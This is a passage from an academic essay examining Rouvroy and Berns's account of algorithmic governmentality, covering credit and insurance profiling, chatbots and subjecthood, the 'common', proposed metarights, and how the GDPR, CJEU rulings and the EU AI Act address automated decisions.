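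Looking may not be enough. Rouvroy argues in her chapter that transparency tools keep people "sealed inside" the algorithmic reality, with no time or place to contest anything even if everything became visible. The study supports her in one respect, since researchers asked the questions and read the diaries, and no platform had to take notice. Yet in the *Réseaux* article, Rouvroy and Berns recommend knowledge, even technical knowledge, of the gap between people and their statistical representations, and the 47 participants were doing something very similar.

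A guided study cannot show how people behave without guidance. To support Rouvroy, researchers would have to find that most unguided users neither know nor guess how companies profile them, and that those who do guess act no differently. To test her critics' view, an insurer could show a random half of its customers their profiles and follow both halves for a year or two. If the informed half drove differently, that would be evidence of influence. Showing that profiling had shaped who they were would take further evidence, for instance that they described themselves differently or kept their new habits after the box was gone. Neither result would test Rouvroy's narrower claim about procedures, which depends on whether anything the driver says can change the price.

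### Chatbots

The distinction between signs and signals becomes harder to maintain when the software itself talks. In 2017 Rouvroy briefly mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned by imitating conversations on Twitter and soon began to produce racist and sexist insults. She used it to show that algorithms absorb the prejudices of the society that supplies their data. She was not concerned there with what happens to the person talking to the chatbot.

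*Why do I flake at the last minute?* (2025), an article in the journal *Discourse Studies*, examines conversations in which people ask chatbots about themselves, sampled from two large datasets, LMSYS-CHAT-1M and WildChat. It presents them as reproducing neoliberal ways of talking about emotional regulation and personal responsibility. Someone who asks the question in the title is already evaluating themselves as a hyper-subject would, and the reply comes in words they can accept or dispute. The exchange involves both sides of Rouvroy's contrast, because the software calculates with those words as signals while the user reads them as signs.

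Others have since claimed that such systems do make subjects. *Digital Governmentality* (2025), which applies Foucault to large language models such as ChatGPT, argues that they bring about "new modes of subjectivation" and quietly shape what users do. *Encountering Generative AI* (2025) considers the question for young adults and treats selfhood as partly a matter of who has the authority to interpret one's experience. The *Discourse Studies* article has the most direct evidence on how these conversations go, but transcripts end when the user logs off, so they cannot show whether anyone stopped cancelling on their friends or came to see themselves as unreliable.

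It is unclear how Rouvroy's criterion applies to these conversations. The user who asks why they cancel plans seems to be giving an account of themselves, as Butler's principle requires. But Rouvroy also places the process "between individuals", who address one another in language. If that condition is essential, confiding in a chatbot cannot replace a hearing, however fluent the reply. Rouvroy would then need to explain what a human listener adds. Her courtroom example suggests one answer, which is that a judge who hears the account can be moved by it and has to decide something as a result.

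## Norms nobody debated and the loss of a common world

A judge applies a rule written in advance, so a defendant can dispute the rule as well as the facts. Rouvroy and Berns think that people profiled by institutions have no such rule to dispute. This is what they mean when they call algorithmic government "a-normative".

### How the norm comes to follow behaviour

Traditional statisticians compare people with an average. Data miners, as Rouvroy and Berns describe them in the *Réseaux* article, break each case into coded fragments and reassemble it from correlations, relating it only to a shifting system of other measurements. In an interview with the journal *Statistique et société*, Rouvroy (2014) adds that statisticians used to discard cases far from the average as noise, whereas data miners keep them. An unusual person could once object that statistics hold for large numbers and not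 for individuals, but that objection is harder to make to data miners who claim to have counted the unusual cases too.

The categories are also unfamiliar. People whom the police stop because of their ethnicity know what they have in common and can organise. The lender's applicants who apply at night, own old telephones and have recently moved have no name or association, and next month's analysis may split them up. Rouvroy and Berns concluded in 2010 that collective action against such classifications becomes "unthinkable", even when the effects are discriminatory. That goes too far, because people who move often and own old telephones may well be younger or poorer than average, and a neutral-looking criterion can put women or an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, which lawyers call indirect discrimination. But no single applicant can discover this, because it requires comparing results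 across many applicants.

Rouvroy and Berns also claim that the norm now adjusts to behaviour, whereas in a prison or a school people have to adapt to the norm. In algorithmic government, everything people do, regular or irregular, feeds the statistical body, and the norm shifts with it. The lender's 12 per cent came from 240 defaults among 2,000 borrowers. Suppose 500 more people who fit the risk profile take the expensive loan and only 10 default. The default rate becomes 250 in 2,500, so the risk score falls to 10 per cent without anyone at the lender deciding that 10 is a fairer figure than 12.

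For the same reason, errors do not put the system in crisis. Each borrower who repays despite a bad score is evidence against the prediction, but the lender records the repayment and uses it to improve the model. Rouvroy and Berns contrast this with Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, who showed that even living organisms change through failure and conflict. They say that a crisis in politics is a moment when people have to decide without being certain, and that a system never reaches such a moment if it treats every failure as more data.

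Rouvroy and Berns are right that nothing inside a risk-scoring model forces anyone to reconsider it, but events in the Netherlands suggest that people outside it still can. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a model that selected claims for checking. Parents, journalists and members of parliament had turned the errors into a crisis.

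### What designers decide

Before anyone can predict default, someone has to define it, perhaps as one missed payment or as ninety days of arrears. Someone also has to choose the risk score above which applicants pay more. Lowering that threshold penalises more people who would have repaid, while raising it leaves the lender with more bad debts. These choices are norms in the ordinary sense, and the definition of default is the kind of convention that Desrosières found behind official statistics.

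Rouvroy and Berns anticipated this objection. They concede in the *Réseaux* article that even very autonomous machines depend on their initial design, reflect their designers' expectations and worldview, and meet someone's demand. In their definition of algorithmic governmentality, they put the prefix of "(a)normative" in brackets. They insist only that profiling reconstructs individual cases by correlation, without referring them to a general norm.

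The concession answers critics who accuse Rouvroy and Berns of thinking that profiles arise by themselves, but it does not support their further claim that data mining no longer rests on any convention. Nobody at the lender decided in advance that people who move house are bad risks, so they are right on that point. But a rule such as "charge more to anyone above 8 per cent" is as general as a statute, because it applies to every applicant and stays the same while the scores change, until a manager changes it. "A-normative" therefore describes the search for correlations, but not the choice of what to predict or how to use the prediction.

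Rouvroy's later interviews come closer to this view. In *Statistique et société*, she says that the absence of convention guarantees only a façade of objectivity, which hides prevailing social norms and so puts them beyond discussion. Large companies benefit, because any difference in treatment that makes economic sense automatically looks legitimate. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics* (2020), she says that industrial interests currently determine the "objective functions", the quantities that designers set a system to maximise or minimise. In a 2022 interview with Athanasiadou and Klumbytė, she warns that people who fail to question these functions give up the chance to decide whether to deploy the system at all.

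On this later view, the norms exist, but the people who live under them never debated them. This is more defensible than the claim of a-normativity, and more useful, because a regulator can ask to see a target and a threshold.

### Pricing the victims of violence

Rouvroy gives the example of a life insurer that searches online forums for victims of domestic violence. In the *Statistique et société* interview she grants that excluding victims could be economically rational and "actuarially justified", but calls it socially unjust. Actuarial justice requires everyone to pay for their own risk, so cautious or lucky customers can complain if they subsidise the others. At Rouvroy and Stiegler's seminar she contrasted this with the idea that society should show solidarity with people who might become victims of domestic violence. Such a debate would be about which principle to apply, a question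 more data would not settle.

She also points out that perfect prediction would leave insurance without a purpose. Suppose 1,000 people each seem to run a 1 per cent risk of losing 100,000 euros. If each pays 1,000 euros, the pool covers the ten expected losses. An insurer who knew which ten people would suffer them would charge those ten 100,000 euros each and the other 990 nothing, and nobody would have reason to buy a policy. No insurer can predict this well, but as insurers divide the pool more finely, they shift more of the cost to the people most likely to need help.

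Insurers have treated victims this way without data mining. In 1994, staff of a subcommittee of the United States House of Representatives reported that eight of the country's sixteen largest insurers considered domestic violence when deciding whom to cover or what to charge. Many states later restricted the practice. This history supports Rouvroy's view that the dispute is political, and it shows that people can challenge a category collectively when the category has a name and the people in it have advocates. Rouvroy and Berns need a harder case, in which the insurer relies on a pattern of sleepless nights and changes of address, and neither the insurer nor the customer knows that the pattern identifies victims of violence.

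### Why the common needs differences

At the seminar, Rouvroy described the individual whom companies constantly measure as "a multitude without others". Such a person has many profiles, but they all describe her own presumed wishes and risks, and none belongs to someone else who could disagree or ask for help. A policyholder who pays exactly for her own risk is in a similar position, because she no longer shares risk with the other policyholders.

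Rouvroy and Berns call what is missing "the common", the space between people in which they appear to and address one another. They think saving it is more important than strengthening the individual. The common depends on "disparateness", an idea they take from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon and from Deleuze's reading of him, and does not mean agreement or a shared identity.

The left and right eyes receive slightly different flat images, and the brain uses the mismatch to perceive depth, which neither image contains. Simondon thought that new forms arise more generally from differences that nobody has yet reconciled. This can happen in an argument about insurance, where the insurer sees a risk and the woman sees a wrong that someone has done to her. If they have to answer each other, perhaps before a court or a parliament, they may arrive at a rule that neither had in mind, such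 as sharing the cost among all policyholders. If the insurer only reads her messages and changes the price, they never have to answer each other.

Rouvroy and Berns also explain why a network of data cannot replace the common. Deleuze and Guattari had praised the "rhizome", a network without centre or hierarchy, as a way to resist oppressive social orders. Data mining looks like a rhizome because it can connect anything with anything and gives no special place to the normal man. Rouvroy and Berns accept that it removes old hierarchies, but deny that it makes anyone free in the strong sense. It connects pieces of data rather than people, personalised offers arrive before anyone has formed a wish, and the system is meant to exclude whatever it has not foreseen.

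Rouvroy broadened her idea of the common in later interviews. In 2014 she located it in disagreement, which makes places for debate necessary, and in the bodily capacity to be affected by someone else's suffering. In 2020 she called it "the fourth person singular" and included whatever data leaves out, such as organic life. She recommended building a house or planting a vegetable garden together rather than expressing outrage on Facebook, which she thinks feeds the system. In the 2022 interview with Athanasiadou and colleagues, she was also concerned with future generations and people who leave no digital trace.

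These are serious concerns, but the wider notion is less useful for the argument about subjects. A forest cannot address anyone or ask for an explanation, so it cannot take part in the exchange through which, in the 2013 account, people become subjects. The claim that the common is shrinking also needs evidence. Rouvroy and Berns cite the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's fear that filtered information will radicalise opinion and destroy shared experience, but they do not measure either effect.

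### The court and the three metarights

In her 2013 chapter, Rouvroy defends the law for qualities people usually consider faults, including its slowness and inefficiency. Delay gives people time to dispute both the facts and the rule.

At the seminar she added that law has its own way of establishing truth. A confession counts as true in court because the law gives it that value, whether or not it matches what happened. She worried that lawyers were abandoning such methods and relying on facts supplied by economists and other experts. She also mentioned software that advises judges on early release. A judge who releases a prisoner against its advice takes personal responsibility if the prisoner reoffends, so judges are tempted to follow it. The courts, which Rouvroy offers as an alternative to profiling, may therefore come to depend on profiling themselves. Going to court also takes money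 and time that many people refused a loan don't have.

In 2010, Rouvroy and Berns named three "metarights" that the law should protect: the right to forget and be forgotten, the right to disobey, and the right to give an account of oneself. They wrote that no legal text had ever recognised these rights as such, but that the law takes for granted that people can forget, disobey and give an account of themselves. A contract, for example, binds people who might otherwise forget their promises.

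Forgetting once needed little protection, because most of what people said and did soon fell into obscurity. Permanent records can tie people to their past actions and make it hard to start again. The right to give an account rests on the principle Rouvroy takes from Butler. Rouvroy and Berns hope the three rights will give people a place outside the recorded data from which to question it.

The right to disobey requires rules to leave disobedience physically possible, so that people can experiment and bring a bad rule before a judge. People who disobey can still be punished. A passenger with a disputed pass can ride the train, receive a fine from the inspector and contest it. If an automatic gate rejects her pass, she cannot board, and there is no offence for a court to consider. But few people would want a bank vault that leaves burglary possible, so Rouvroy and Berns need a way to tell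 which rules people should be able to break, and they do not provide one.

### Why individual data rights miss the target

Rouvroy and Berns criticize privacy and data protection law for "methodological individualism" because it puts barriers around an identified person. Even a right to anonymity is of limited use when profilers can work with anonymous records and other people's data. At the seminar, Rouvroy said that rights over personal data are necessary but do not apply to everything she was describing.

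Rouvroy's alternatives are collective. According to the summary of her *Statistique et société* interview, she calls for public control of decision systems, through legislation or professional codes, rather than more individual power over data. In 2020 she wanted the European Union to use strong competition law and suitable fines. In her conversation with Athanasiadou and colleagues, she argues that consent to data processing should be a collective right as well as an individual one, because a government is legitimate only if the governed consent to it. She also suggests, very tentatively, a transnational constitution that would bind corporations as well as states.

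### What European law now provides

European law already grants part of what Rouvroy and Berns wanted. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This comes close to the right to give an account, although people may have to give it to a bank employee, for example, rather than a judge.

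The Court of Justice of the European Union has since strengthened these rights in two cases about credit scores. In the first, a bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency even when another company formally refuses the loan.

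The case of Dun and Bradstreet Austria began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month. In February 2025 the court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

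This ruling largely answers the 2010 claim that unintelligible algorithms make all challenges impossible. But an applicant who learns that staying longer at the same address would have improved her score knows only how to satisfy the norm. She may still not know why the lender should be allowed to count house moves against her.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human took part, unless other European law already gives them that right. Rouvroy's insurer would have to explain its decision, but the article does not forbid it to charge victims more. The Act also bans predictions that someone will commit a crime if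 they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, which comes closer to her concern about judging people for what they might do.

These provisions are from the GDPR and the AI Act as originally adopted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both through its "Digital Omnibus". One amendment would let a company treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Another would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. The Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026, by up to sixteen months for uses such as credit scoring. Any changes adopted since then will appear in the current consolidated texts.

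The objection about anonymous data is now much weaker for loans and insurance. A lender can build a profile from anonymous records, but the score becomes personal data once the lender attaches it to a named applicant. The objection still applies to a shop display that reacts to passers-by without identifying them. Small effects can also fall outside Article 22, since an extra 50 euros on a plane ticket would probably not count as significant. The GDPR has no general equivalent of the right to disobey, but it protects forgetting by giving people a right to have data erased in some circumstances. However, deleting one borrower's records does not necessarily remove the correlations a lender has already drawn from them.

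Collective challenges are at least possible, because the GDPR allows non-profit organisations to represent people who complain. Borrowers with nothing else in common could therefore act together if someone discovered what linked them. The AI Act also requires public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, though this is among the rules the Commission proposed to postpone. The assessment would make a lender consider who might be harmed, but it would not require a public debate about whether moving house should make a loan more expensive.
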